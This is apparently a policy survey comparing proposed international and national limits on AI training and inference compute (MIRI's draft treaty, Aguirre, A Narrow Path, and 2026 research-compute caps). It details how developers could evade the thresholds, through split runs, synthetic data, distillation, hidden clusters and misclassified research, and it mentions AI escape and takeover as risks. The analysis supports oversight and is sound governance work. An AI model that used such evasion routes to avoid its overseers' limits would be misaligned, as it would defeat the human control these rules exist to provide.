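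Scher and colleagues suggest that the technical body might need to lower the limit from sixteen H100s to eight, the number Scher gave in his August 2025 talk. That change would only extend the 73 days to about five months. It would also apply the rules to more owners and make enforcement harder. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university lab. Scher and colleagues already expect that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

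Limited memory would make the largest models harder to modify. V3's 671 billion parameters occupy about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each, so 16 H100s could hold and run the whole model without inspection. Training all the parameters conventionally needs several times as much memory, because the chips must also store the calculated errors and a running record of earlier adjustments. Techniques that train only a small set of added parameters need much less. The 73-day figure is therefore more realistic for a smaller model, or for a partial modification of V3, than for retraining all of it.

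A run of this kind would still be illegal. Article V bars owners of small clusters from using them for prohibited training, and the developer would have to report any run above 10^22 FLOP before starting it. But inspectors would have no cameras or network records from the site, so they would have to rely on chip sales records, intelligence and whistleblowers, to whom the agreement offers protection and asylum.

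### Splitting a large run into small ones

A developer might also try to stay within the limits by splitting post-training into smaller runs. The thresholds apply to each training run, and neither draft has a rule for adding runs together. Suppose a developer post-trains the same model in 11 successive runs of 9.9 × 10^21 FLOP each. The total is about 1.09 × 10^23 FLOP, which is over the post-training limit, but no single run would need to be reported. Sixteen H100s could finish all 11 runs in about 80 days. A declared facility with 10,000 H100s could finish one about every 17 minutes at the same utilisation, unless the technical body had slowed its links.

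Inspectors could argue that a planned series of fine-tuning runs should count as one training run, because the drafts define a training run to include a whole hyperparameter search, which involves many trial runs. This would be easier to show if one company had written the plan than if several companies had modified a public model in turn, each publishing its version for the next.

Each run above 10^22 FLOP needs approval, so inspectors could refuse the second or third in a series. The November agreement also restricts research into training methods designed specifically to evade the thresholds, but this would not necessarily stop a developer from repeating an ordinary fine-tuning run, which takes no new research.

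A drafter could close much of the gap by counting all the post-training that a model and its descendants receive after the agreement takes effect. Starting that count at zero would allow some fine-tuning of V3, even though it is already over the ceiling. Inspectors would still have to trace the history of downloaded models.

Governments could end up in a serious dispute over how to count runs. Both drafts presume that unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at creating superintelligence. Other states could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyber operations or military force. The two sides could first take the question to the council, but under the November agreement the council acts only if the United States and China both agree. When Scher and colleagues announced the agreement, they planned further work on how signatories might circumvent it and on the reasons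 for the thresholds.

### Synthetic data and teacher models

The limits also leave out the inference that produces synthetic data, which is model output used for training.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes an existing 7-billion-parameter model on 20 million answers generated by V3, each 10,000 tokens long. Generating the answers takes about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and the fine-tuning takes 8.4 × 10^21. Only the fine-tuning clearly counts as a training run, and it is too small to need a report, even though the whole project uses 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Sixteen unmonitored H100s could do all of it in about 17 days at 50 per cent utilisation, although utilisation during inference is often lower.

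The difference grows if the developer keeps only some of the answers. If V3 wrote ten answers for every one the developer kept, generating them would take about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the entire post-training limit, while the fine-tuning would still take 8.4 × 10^21 FLOP. Inspectors at a declared facility could see such a large inference job, but they would have no threshold to apply to it.

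The definition works better for a model that trains on its own output. A developer might have a model write solutions to problems, fine-tune it on the correct ones and repeat with the improved model. This closely resembles RL, and an inspector could reasonably call it iterative self-play, which the definition covers. The inspector could then count the whole loop, including the inference, as one training run. That argument would be much harder to make about a separate teacher model that wrote its answers months earlier, in another country and perhaps for another customer.

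The November agreement would apply two checks only to training runs above 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors would see all the training data, and the technical body could leave distillation from very large models off its list of approved techniques.

The compute that went into the teacher does not count towards the student's total either. V3's pre-training would be illegal under the agreement, but a student could learn from V3 using less than a hundredth of the permitted training compute. If the student only imitates V3, this spreads an existing ability without advancing the most capable models, and the agreement mainly aims to prevent such advances. The practice is more worrying if the developer can check the answers automatically and keep only the best, since the student then learns from answers better than V3's average. The developer could use that student to produce the next set of answers and repeat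 the process, possibly improving on the original teacher without reporting a training run.

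## Limits on computing speed and licences for modified models

Repeated distillation would be a much less useful way around a training ceiling if the teacher's compute counted towards the student's total. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre proposes counting it and limiting how fast a finished model may run. Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. *A Narrow Path*, which Andrea Miotti and his co-authors published in 2024 and revised in April 2025, also combines a cap on total compute with a speed limit. Under this plan, from the campaign group ControlAI, developers would also need a licence to build on or modify an approved model.

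Both plans set the training ceiling at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's ceiling for new models and about 300 times V3's pre-training compute. Many very capable models would be legal under this ceiling, so the rules for running and modifying them matter more.

### The limits in *Keep the Future Human*

Aguirre would cap the total compute behind any output of an AI model at 10^27 FLOP. In March 2025, this was more than developers had used for any existing system. He would also cap the computing speed a model uses to produce outputs at 10^20 FLOP/s.

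A developer whose model passed either of two lower thresholds, 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s, would have to report the compute used to train and run it, at first as a quarterly estimate. In a later phase, every output would carry a cryptographic record of total compute and computing speed. Koopmanschap and Barten classify these figures as licensing thresholds, but Aguirre bases his licences on capabilities. He would require approval before training for any system that was highly autonomous, general and intelligent, whatever its compute.

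The technical appendixes to the essay *Keep the Future Human* come closer to licensing compute itself. They would require a fast-connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s to get regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing, whether for training or inference. The governor, by default the company that sold the chips, would see how much computation the chips did but would not need access to the model or its data.

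Under Aguirre's example timetable, the United States would first ask companies that operate there or use American-made chips to stop any run above the ceiling. It would then negotiate an agreement with China and other countries that can make advanced chips. An international agency would collect the compute reports and could lower the limits as algorithms improved.

Aguirre wants a speed limit partly because people cannot supervise a system that works much faster than they do. He compares human supervisors to a chief executive whose employees all work a hundred times faster than she does. The most capable systems also need a lot of compute during inference, so a limit on training compute alone would leave out part of what makes them capable. He presents the caps as a backstop against superintelligence and accepts that, unless set quite low, they would probably still allow AI powerful enough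 to disrupt society.

### What the speed limit applies to

Aguirre applies the limit in some places to a model, in others to a system of connected models and other software, and in others to a series of outputs. The formal definition in the appendixes applies it to a series of outputs, dividing the compute used to produce each output by the time since the previous one. For a model answering at a steady rate, Aguirre treats the result as roughly the speed of the cluster running it.

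The formal definition and the approximation can differ by a factor of a million. A model with 10^12 active parameters needs about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token. If it writes 50 tokens a second in one conversation, it uses 10^14 FLOP/s, a millionth of the 10^20 FLOP/s cap. A cluster running a million such conversations would reach the cap. The conversations should count separately under the formal definition, since nothing in one affects the answers in another, but the approximation combines them because it uses the cluster's total speed.

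The formal definition fits Aguirre's purpose better. A million copies are much harder to supervise if they share their work, and the compute used by all of them then contributes to later outputs. But inspectors could measure a cluster's speed far more easily than they could trace which outputs had influenced others.

Neither method limits the speed of pre-training, because a model in pre-training is not yet producing a series of outputs. A developer with 10^21 FLOP/s of chips could therefore reach 10^27 FLOP in about 12 days, if the governor gave permission. Training between outputs does count toward the speed, because an output's total compute includes the training behind it. If a developer fine-tuned a model with 10^24 FLOP during the 12 hours between two answers, the next answer would have a speed of about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, nearly a quarter of the cap. Aguirre does not discuss this case,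 so he may not have intended the result.

### How a modified model inherits compute

Aguirre's accounting includes every computation that could have changed a given output, including data preparation, pre-training, fine-tuning and the inference that produced the output. It should also cover RL rollouts, since the weight updates depend on them. A developer who was unsure whether a computation had affected the output would have to include it.

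A fine-tuned model's total consists of the original model's compute, the fine-tuning and the preparation of the fine-tuning data. A distilled model also inherits its teacher's training compute. Take the earlier example of a student with 7 billion parameters, pre-trained on 2 trillion tokens and then fine-tuned on 800,000 answers from V3:

- V3's pre-training: 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- the student's pre-training: 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP
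- writing the answers and fine-tuning on them: 9.3 × 10^20 FLOP

The total is about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, 40 times the compute used to pre-train the student. MIRI's drafts would treat the fine-tuning as a separate run of 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP.

Each model's compute total includes that of the model it was built from, so a developer would gain nothing by splitting post-training into small runs or by starting from another company's model. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would rarely block harmless changes. A model that had used 99 per cent of the allowance would still have 10^25 FLOP left, about three times the compute used to pre-train V3.

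Aguirre expects developers to use much of a fixed compute allowance for specialised training. He suggests they might pre-train a general model with half of it and use the rest to make the model extremely good at a narrow range of tasks. That would permit 5 × 10^26 FLOP of post-training, 5,000 times MIRI's limit for a single run.

The accounting also affects systems that combine models. If two models were each trained with 6 × 10^26 FLOP, both would be legal, but an answer that drew on both would total 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP and exceed the cap on outputs. The developer could object that the appendixes state the ceiling as a limit on training a model, and that neither model exceeds it.

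Aguirre stops tracing inherited compute wherever a person has significantly changed the input. Without such a rule, a model trained on web text would inherit the compute of every chatbot whose answers people had edited and posted online. But he does not define a significant change, so a developer could pay people to rewrite a teacher model's answers and claim that the new model did not inherit the teacher's compute. He also leaves out trial models that people discard. A developer who trained ten models and picked the best by hand could therefore omit the other nine, but would apparently have to count them if a program made the choice.

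Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that ambiguities in how to count compute can create loopholes, and they want accounting rules that do not discourage developers from reducing risks. Under Aguirre's rules, fine-tuning a model to refuse dangerous requests uses the same allowance as fine-tuning it to be more capable, although this would matter only near the ceiling. He would leave the detailed standard to bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

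### The limits in *A Narrow Path*

In their summary of *A Narrow Path*, Miotti and his co-authors say they want to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. Aguirre describes their plan as more centralised than his own because it would put all frontier development under a single international body. He would support it, but thinks it needs more political will.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the plan starts regulation at 10^25 FLOP and 10^17 FLOP/s and sets its prohibitions at 10^27 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP/s. The thresholds for regulation also appear in ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief on national licensing. Under the brief, developers would need a Training Licence for models above 10^25 FLOP, and cloud providers and data centres above 10^17 FLOP/s would need a Compute Licence. The brief does not mention the prohibitions. In its *2025 AI Action Plan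 Comments* (2025), ControlAI describes *A Narrow Path* as its comprehensive policy proposal.

Whether a provider or data centre needs a Compute Licence depends on its computing capacity, whatever model it runs. A data centre used only for inference would need one too, although ControlAI's stated aim is to prevent the misuse of large-scale computing for unregulated AI development. Licence holders would have to track their hardware and check who their customers were, but they would not face a quota on inference.

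Koopmanschap and Barten list an upper limit on processing speed of 10^19 FLOP/s without saying whether it applies to training, inference or both. If it caps a facility's capacity, in line with the Compute Licence, it would restrict both, and a data centre with much more than 10,000 H100s would have to shrink or split up. If it caps only training speed, a larger facility could still run inference for customers, provided inspectors could tell which work its chips were doing.

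### What the limits allow

At the 16-bit speed that the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies treaty uses for an H100, the limits convert as follows:

| | Aguirre | *A Narrow Path* |
|---|---|---|
| Upper speed limit | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^19 FLOP/s |
| H100s at full speed | About 101,000 | About 10,100 |
| Time to reach 10^27 FLOP | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| Tokens per second, 10^12 active parameters | 50 million | 5 million |
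| Lower speed threshold | 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
| H100s at full speed | About 1,010 | About 101 |
| Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | 116 days | 3.2 years |

At 50 per cent utilisation, a cluster rated at 10^20 FLOP/s would take about 231 days to reach 10^27 FLOP, and one rated at 10^19 would take more than six years.

A limit on computing speed also has to specify the numerical precision. Aguirre estimates that 10^18 FLOP/s corresponds to roughly 1,000 H100s or 100 of NVIDIA's newer B200s. But at 16-bit precision a B200 is only a little more than twice as fast as an H100, so reaching that speed would take more than 400 B200s. His figure of 100 is correct only at lower precision. The same cluster could therefore be above or below a limit depending on the precision inspectors assumed.

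The tenfold difference between the upper limits could determine whether a large commercial service exceeds the limit. The hypothetical service described earlier, which writes 100 million answers of 10,000 tokens a day, averages about 11.6 million tokens a second. With V3 it would need about 8.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s, less than 1 per cent of Aguirre's cap. With a model of 10^12 active parameters it would need 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is less than a quarter of Aguirre's cap but more than twice the limit in *A Narrow Path*. If that limit applied to each facility, the company would have to divide the service between at least three sites.

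### Time to respond to a violation

A limit on each facility's computing speed gives other states a minimum time to discover a prohibited training run. A facility at 10^19 FLOP/s that switched from serving customers to training a new model would need more than three years to pass 10^27 FLOP. At 10^20 FLOP/s, it would need less than four months.

The slower limit is almost exactly the combined speed of 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the smallest facility that satellites reliably detect. A smaller secret site would therefore need more than three years to train a model above the ceiling. But Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the largest of these could train such a model in about four months.

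The lower thresholds would be hard to enforce by satellite. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents may have the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and has no noticeable external cooling.

A speed limit gives much less warning of prohibited post-training. A developer who started with a legal model trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP would need only another 10^26 to pass the ceiling, which would take 12 days at 10^20 FLOP/s or 116 days at 10^19. If a small RL run made a model dangerous without taking it past the ceiling, inspectors would find no violation of the compute limits.

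### Many copies of one model

A speed limit also restricts how much work a single system can do, but Aguirre's limit is loose. He argues that the world does not need "a server farm full of a million digital geniuses", but his limit of 10^20 FLOP/s is enough to run a million copies of a model with 10^12 active parameters, each writing 50 tokens a second, or about 27 million copies of V3 at the same speed. These figures assume full chip utilisation, which is unusual in inference, but the work of half as many copies would not be much easier to supervise.

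A developer could also run the same model in ten clusters, each just below the cap. Aguirre's formal definition would count them together only if the copies used one another's results. He suggests enforcing this with chips that connect only to others on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster.

That would hinder large training runs, which depend on fast links, more than it would hinder copies that divide up a research project. The copies can exchange short messages over an ordinary network. A person who passed messages between clusters and substantially rewrote them might break the chain of inherited compute. Inspectors would need records of what the copies exchanged as well as a list of connected chips.

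Aguirre concedes that both caps will become harder to maintain. As chips get faster, a fixed speed limit will apply to ever smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps to single chips. Better algorithms also weaken both caps. He cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that rate held for the most capable systems, 10^27 FLOP would achieve after three years what took about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP at the start. Aguirre would let the agency lower the caps, but he accepts that compute limits may in time stop being useful. He argues that even temporary limits would provide valuable time.

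In response to the announcement of *A Narrow Path* on the discussion forum LessWrong, a reader made the related objection that monitoring large data centres does little to stop people from improving algorithms. The Application Licence partly addresses this because it depends on what a modified model can do, regardless of how little compute the change took.

### The Application Licence

Under ControlAI's brief, a developer who wanted to build an application on a licensed model would need an Application Licence. The regulator would check that any modifications still met the safety rules, particularly if they increased the model's capabilities. Approval would be automatic for applications with "no significant capability upgrades". Every such application would therefore need a licence, and the increase in capability would determine whether the regulator had to examine it, although Koopmanschap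 and Barten describe the increase as triggering the licence itself.

Suppose a company takes a licensed model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and uses 10^21 FLOP of RL to make it much better at breaking into computer systems. The RL adds one part in 20,000 to the model's training compute and is a tenth of the amount at which MIRI's drafts would require approval, but the Application Licence would still require a review. Another company might teach the model several new languages with 10^24 FLOP, ten times what MIRI's drafts would allow, and receive automatic approval.

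The licence could also cover improvements that leave the parameters unchanged, since an application includes the software around the model. Mark Pesce points out in *Turing Police* that this software, often called a harness, can make a limited model much more capable, for example by having it try a task repeatedly. He suggests that Google's Gemma 4 with the right harness might nearly match a model powerful enough to need regulation. He warns that almost every application of AI might then need vetting, at considerable cost.

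Automatic approval would reduce that burden, but someone must first establish that an upgrade is insignificant. ControlAI gives no test for this in the brief. It would have an AI Safety Board, advised by scientists, define the key capabilities and thresholds. The board would need tests that cover very different applications, because a model trained to break into computers may score no higher than before on general knowledge or mathematics.

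The regulator would also have to decide what to compare a modified model with. If ten developers in turn each raised a model's score by 2 points, each change might look insignificant compared with the previous version, although together they added 20 points. Comparing each version with the model the regulator first approved would reveal the whole increase. The regulator would then need to keep that original model, or at least its test results, and repeat the tests whenever someone found a better way of prompting it.

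The Application Licence applies only to modifications of licensed models. V3's pre-training used less than 10^25 FLOP, so its developer would not have needed a Training Licence, and other companies could apparently modify V3 without an Application Licence. Even if the Training Licence counted all compute since V3's creation, they could add 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 67 times MIRI's limit for one post-training run, before reaching the threshold. A site with 100 H100s, just small enough to avoid the Compute Licence, could complete a run at MIRI's limit in under 12 days at full speed.

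ControlAI would also prohibit models of any size that can surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape from their designated environment, or improve or develop other AI systems. The last prohibition might rule out distillation, and RL in which a second model grades the attempts, since in both cases one system helps improve another.

starship006 (2024), a blogger, argued that the plan's safety conditions would be costly and that the measures needed to meet them would be unpopular. When a commenter on LessWrong raised a similar objection to the ban on AI improving AI, the authors of *A Narrow Path* replied that it covered only "found systems", meaning those produced by mathematical optimisation and not written by people. This would leave most ordinary software alone. But another reader pointed out that the definition seemed to include ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system,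 whose parameters all come from optimisation.

Aguirre proposes no separate licence for people who modify models and expects the original developer to plan for modification. His risk tiers treat a system as autonomous if people could easily make it so, and he wants risk assessments to assume that users will remove any removable safeguards from widely available models. But a developer cannot test for a training method invented a year after release. The Application Licence would let a regulator examine the result of such a method, but only if the person who used it applied for a licence.

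## Limits on research compute, with customer use left free

ControlAI's Application Licence would let a regulator examine a new training method only after somebody had used it. Several American proposals from the second half of 2026 would intervene earlier by limiting the share of its computing power that a company may use to make models more capable, leaving the rest for serving customers. These proposals classify computation by its purpose, so they treat a training rollout differently from an answer to a customer, even though the chips do the same work for both.

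The proposals followed an open letter of July 2026. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter, which asked the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" automated AI development. Pacing means delaying the point at which AI systems reach a given level of capability. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) sets out the most detailed procedure. Each company would account for all its chips, publish how it divides them between uses, and then move compute away from capabilities research (work that makes models more capable).

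### Logging and sorting the work

A company would first log every job that its chips run, recording the hours used, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For a research job, it would also record the code and datasets, with links to any AI agent that launched the job and to any further jobs it started. For inference, it would record the model, the number of tokens, usually a transcript, and whether the output feeds into training. This last record would connect a model's answers to the training that uses them, filling the gap that MIRI's thresholds leave around synthetic data.

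The company then converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. The conversion ratios can change the share of compute attributed to research. Suppose 1,000 newer chips do research while 8,000 H100s serve customers. Research takes 20 per cent of the compute if each newer chip counts as two H100s, and 33 per cent if each counts as four. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish their conversion ratios.

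AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the company's computing jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and the company estimates how much of its compute sat idle. It publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method and an estimated error rate. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure, which also lists any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve.

Each disclosure would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company says are not capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If the draws are independent, a project that uses a tenth of the compute used by all such projects has a 96 per cent chance of appearing at least once in a given disclosure. A project that uses a hundredth has a 26 per cent chance, but if it ran all year it would almost certainly appear in at least one of the 26 disclosures.

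Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later move them to documents that carry heavier penalties for false statements, such as a company's financial reports. Some voluntary reporting already exists. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, lists compute allocation as one of its three measures, and the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

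### Internal and external inference

External inference serves an AI company's customers, for example through a chat website or software that sends requests to the model, while internal inference serves the company itself. An engineer at the company and a customer at a bank might ask the same model to fix the same piece of code, and the chips would perform much the same calculations. The two requests differ in which account sent them and what happens to the answer.

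Dean and Larsen classify RL rollouts as internal inference, along with evaluations and the company's own coding agents. Internal inference counts as capabilities compute when it is used for capabilities research. So when a company uses RL to make a model more capable, both the rollouts and the parameter updates count.

| Computation | Category | Counts as capabilities compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training a more capable model | R&D | Yes |
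| RL: updating the model | R&D | Yes, if it makes the model more capable |
| RL: generating rollouts | Internal inference | Yes, if they serve such training |
| Experiments on algorithms and data | R&D | Yes |
| Generating or filtering training data | R&D or internal inference | Yes |
| Staff use of coding agents | Internal inference | Depends on the work |
| Evaluations | Internal inference | Depends on their purpose |
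| Answering customers | External inference | Only if the answers feed back into capabilities |
| Checking for misuse | Safeguard classifiers | No |
| Safety research with little effect on capabilities | Non-capabilities R&D | No |

A limit on research compute would cover more than the treaty drafts measure, and the largest addition is experiments. A company might try hundreds of small changes to its training method, each using less than 10^22 FLOP. The compute thresholds in MIRI's draft treaty would not restrict any of these runs, although other articles of the treaty restrict the research behind them. Under a research limit, they would all count towards the same total.

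Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains why a limit should include experiments. If a government delays large training runs but allows experiments to continue, companies accumulate better algorithms that they have not yet used. Capabilities could then jump when the government approves the next run, and in the meantime another country could steal the algorithms. This is a serious objection to a treaty that limits only large training runs.

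### Drawing the line between capabilities and other research

Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Training a model to follow complicated instructions more reliably would count, since it makes the model more useful as well as easier to control. They devote a supplement to where to draw the line, and accept that it is hard to define precisely. They think the exact wording matters little as long as a company cannot get large capability gains from compute it has classed as something else.

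The wording is ambiguous about small gains. The general rule covers research with any positive effect on capabilities, but the definition of non-capabilities R&D allows a minimal effect. A study of how a model represents facts might make later training slightly more efficient, so an auditor could classify it either way.

*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) is a separate proposal published on the same day, with feedback from Larsen. Westover and Sheffield want a definition that reasonable experts would apply in the same way, and that would still slow progress if companies redescribed their work to avoid it. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet both tests. They make exceptions so that companies can use the remaining compute for safety, and so that people outside the companies can use the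 models, which spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do.

In unclear cases, Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than let capabilities progress go unmeasured. If auditors found the definition too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield would drop the exceptions for narrow safety work, narrow product development or both. Without the safety exception, safety research would compete with capabilities research for the same compute allowance, much as it does near the ceiling in Aguirre's accounting.

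### What a smaller research share would do

Dean and Larsen illustrate the reallocation with an invented company:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customer service that feeds back into capabilities | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer service | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows add up to the capabilities total, which falls from 66 per cent to 20. Some evidence suggests that the starting point is realistic. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that most of Anthropic's compute capacity does not serve customers, citing the company's filing for its stock-market listing.

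In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a period when AI systems improve their successors very quickly) by about a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

A cap of this kind slows research without prohibiting any particular model. A company with a million H100-equivalents might use 15 per cent of them for a single pre-training run. At half their rated speed, those 150,000 chips would pass MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in under four hours and Aguirre's 10^27 in about five months. The cap would allow the run, but the company would have no compute left for other capabilities research until the run finished.

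A percentage limit also allows research compute to grow with the company's total compute. Going from 66 per cent to 20 cuts research compute by 70 per cent, but a company that then expanded to 3.3 times as many chips would have as much research compute as before the cut. An earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary*, proposes a hard cap on total R&D compute, which would prevent this growth. It also proposes a progressive tax below the cap and a ceiling on individual training runs as a backstop against evasion.

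### Errors and loopholes

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic procedure is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies under a real limit would have strong reasons to get around it. They argue that further auditing measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent even then. They base this figure on their own reasoning about how companies might cheat and how auditors could respond. No company is known to have gone through such an audit, so the figure can't be checked against a measured error rate. They add that they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

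Even 6 per cent could matter. If it means 6 per cent of a company's total compute, one that reported 15 per cent could be using 21 per cent, two fifths more than the cap allows. If it means 6 per cent of the reported figure, the true share would be at most about 16 per cent.

Lifland gives the auditor two tasks, which are to check that the compute in view is used as the company claims and that there is no other compute out of view. Dean and Larsen are especially concerned about research done on outside compute and research that a company reports under the wrong category. Because both can happen without anyone telling an outright lie, they would have the company state explicitly in each disclosure that it does neither. They expect executives who are liable for that statement to investigate their staff more carefully, though they admit that leaders could still lie or fail to notice a conspiracy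 below them.

Serving customers could also generate training data. The AI Futures Project, the research group whose blog carried Larsen and Dean's version, had considered this in August. Its *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on any customer data. The November proposal lets a company train on its customers' conversations, but then counts the compute that produced them as capabilities compute.

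Some customers have agreements that the AI company will keep no record of their conversations. The log would contain no transcripts for these customers, so an auditor would have less evidence that the work really came from them. Dean and Larsen cover this traffic in a separate appendix.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety

The August post would set minimum shares for other uses instead of capping capabilities research. For example, companies would have to use at least 70 per cent of their compute for external inference and at least 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for everything else. These figures need some adjustment, because a company with 7 per cent of its chips idle, as in Dean and Larsen's example, could not meet both minimums unless the regulator excluded idle chips from the total.

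The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could reliably separate safety research from capabilities research, since most projects mix the two and companies know far more about them than the regulator would. It would therefore require companies to publish the code and results of work done in the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used the share for capabilities research would be funding work its competitors could use. The drawback is that researchers might avoid testing safety methods on the company's best models, for fear of revealing how those models work. The post suggests starting at about 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm if all of it went to capabilities, and raising the share once the rules work.

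The group's modelling assumes that the safety research would still help capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of compute would. The group acknowledges that with any constant percentage, most of the extra time comes while models are still relatively weak. It would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and the models could help with safety research.

The post offers three other approaches. In the first, a government would require companies to spend all their compute on external inference, which would temporarily stop frontier training. Companies could still prepare data in advance and find more efficient ways to run models. The second would limit companies' internal inference for research to models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. The third, which the group prefers if governments can make it work, would have independent assessors estimate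 the risk from each company and keep it below a maximum.

### Limits that begin only at a risk threshold

The Institute for Progress's August 2026 proposal sets no percentage. It calls for first identifying which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and setting thresholds for them. If a company passed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff either to serving more customers and building new applications, or to work on making automated research safer and society more resilient.

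This is narrower than Dean and Larsen's cap because it applies only to research that AI systems carry out. An RL run that people designed and supervised might not be covered, however much compute it used. The Institute for Progress expects that even paced research could improve AI much faster than research does today. Fist, Khan and colleagues are also less sure that pacing is worthwhile. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they write that they are not certain the benefits outweigh the downsides, and they recommend preparations that would be useful even if the risks turned out to be small.

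The proposal leaves open which activities the thresholds should cover and how far the government should influence where the freed compute goes. Until those questions are answered, it is unclear how the proposal would treat a given training run.

### One country or several

None of these texts is a draft treaty. Dean and Larsen address AI companies, which could begin voluntarily, and mention regulation as a later step. They also list MIRI's international agreement among the durable policies that the extra year could make possible. The August post is about US federal regulation but discusses how an international version would differ. The Institute for Progress writes for American policymakers. Two of its 23 recommendations are about international cooperation, and one of these would use the US dialogue with China to draw up joint guidelines and prepare verification measures.

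Some analysts think the United States could act alone. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the country has about nine times as much AI compute as China and so has room to slow down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not learn from American models and methods. On this view, limits on American compute would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it.

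The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped, so it expects domestic limits to gain at most about a year of extra time. An agreement between states could gain years or even decades but would be harder to set up. The two governments would have to agree on auditors, and they would probably want equipment in the data centres that could detect deception by states as well as companies. Without preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time because neither could check how the other was using them.

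Under a long agreement, each country would also accumulate chips that serve customers but could be switched to research if the agreement collapsed. Dean and Larsen's example company would more than triple its research compute by returning to its old allocation. The AI Futures Project considers this much more dangerous in an international agreement than in domestic regulation, and its longer plan, *AI 2040*, proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" in response.

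## What changed in the drafts after reasoning models appeared

The table lists the drafts in date order. The first three began before OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. The last row is a proposal to companies, not a treaty.

| Draft | Training ceiling (FLOP) | Rule on post-training | Rule on inference | Stated role of reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAISC, 2023 | 10^23 outside a joint laboratory; 2.5 × 10^25 for everyone | No separate limit known | No ceiling | Too early |
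| Aguirre, first version, November 2023 | A hard limit | No separate limit known | A hard limit | Too early |
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty, November 2023, revised 2025 | Regulation above 10^21 | Not mentioned in their summary | No ceiling | None known |
| *A Narrow Path*, October 2024, revised April 2025 | 10^27 | Licence for modified models | Speed limit of 10^19 FLOP/s, which may cover inference | None known |
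| Aguirre, March 2025 | 10^27 | Counts towards the total | Speed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s | Capable systems need a lot of inference |
| Scholefield and colleagues, March 2025 | Audits above a level left to safety institutes | Left to the institutes | Left to the institutes | None known |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, June 2025, revised September 2025 | Left to a governing body | Not discussed | No ceiling, but chip licences could restrict it | None known |
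| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty, September 2025 | 10^24 | 10^23 | Allowed under monitoring | None known |
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025, revised April 2026 | 10^24 | 10^23, with approved methods only above 10^22 | Allowed under monitoring | Could weaken the agreement |
| Dean and Larsen, November 2026 | None; a cap on the share of compute used for research | Counts if it makes a model more capable | Free for most customer use | None known |

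The later drafts cover post-training and inference in more detail, but the dates alone don't show that reasoning models caused the change. No author is known to have cited reasoning models as the reason for a new limit on post-training. Aguirre comes closest to citing them as a reason to limit inference, but he already wanted to limit it before any reasoning model existed.

### A survey of eight proposals

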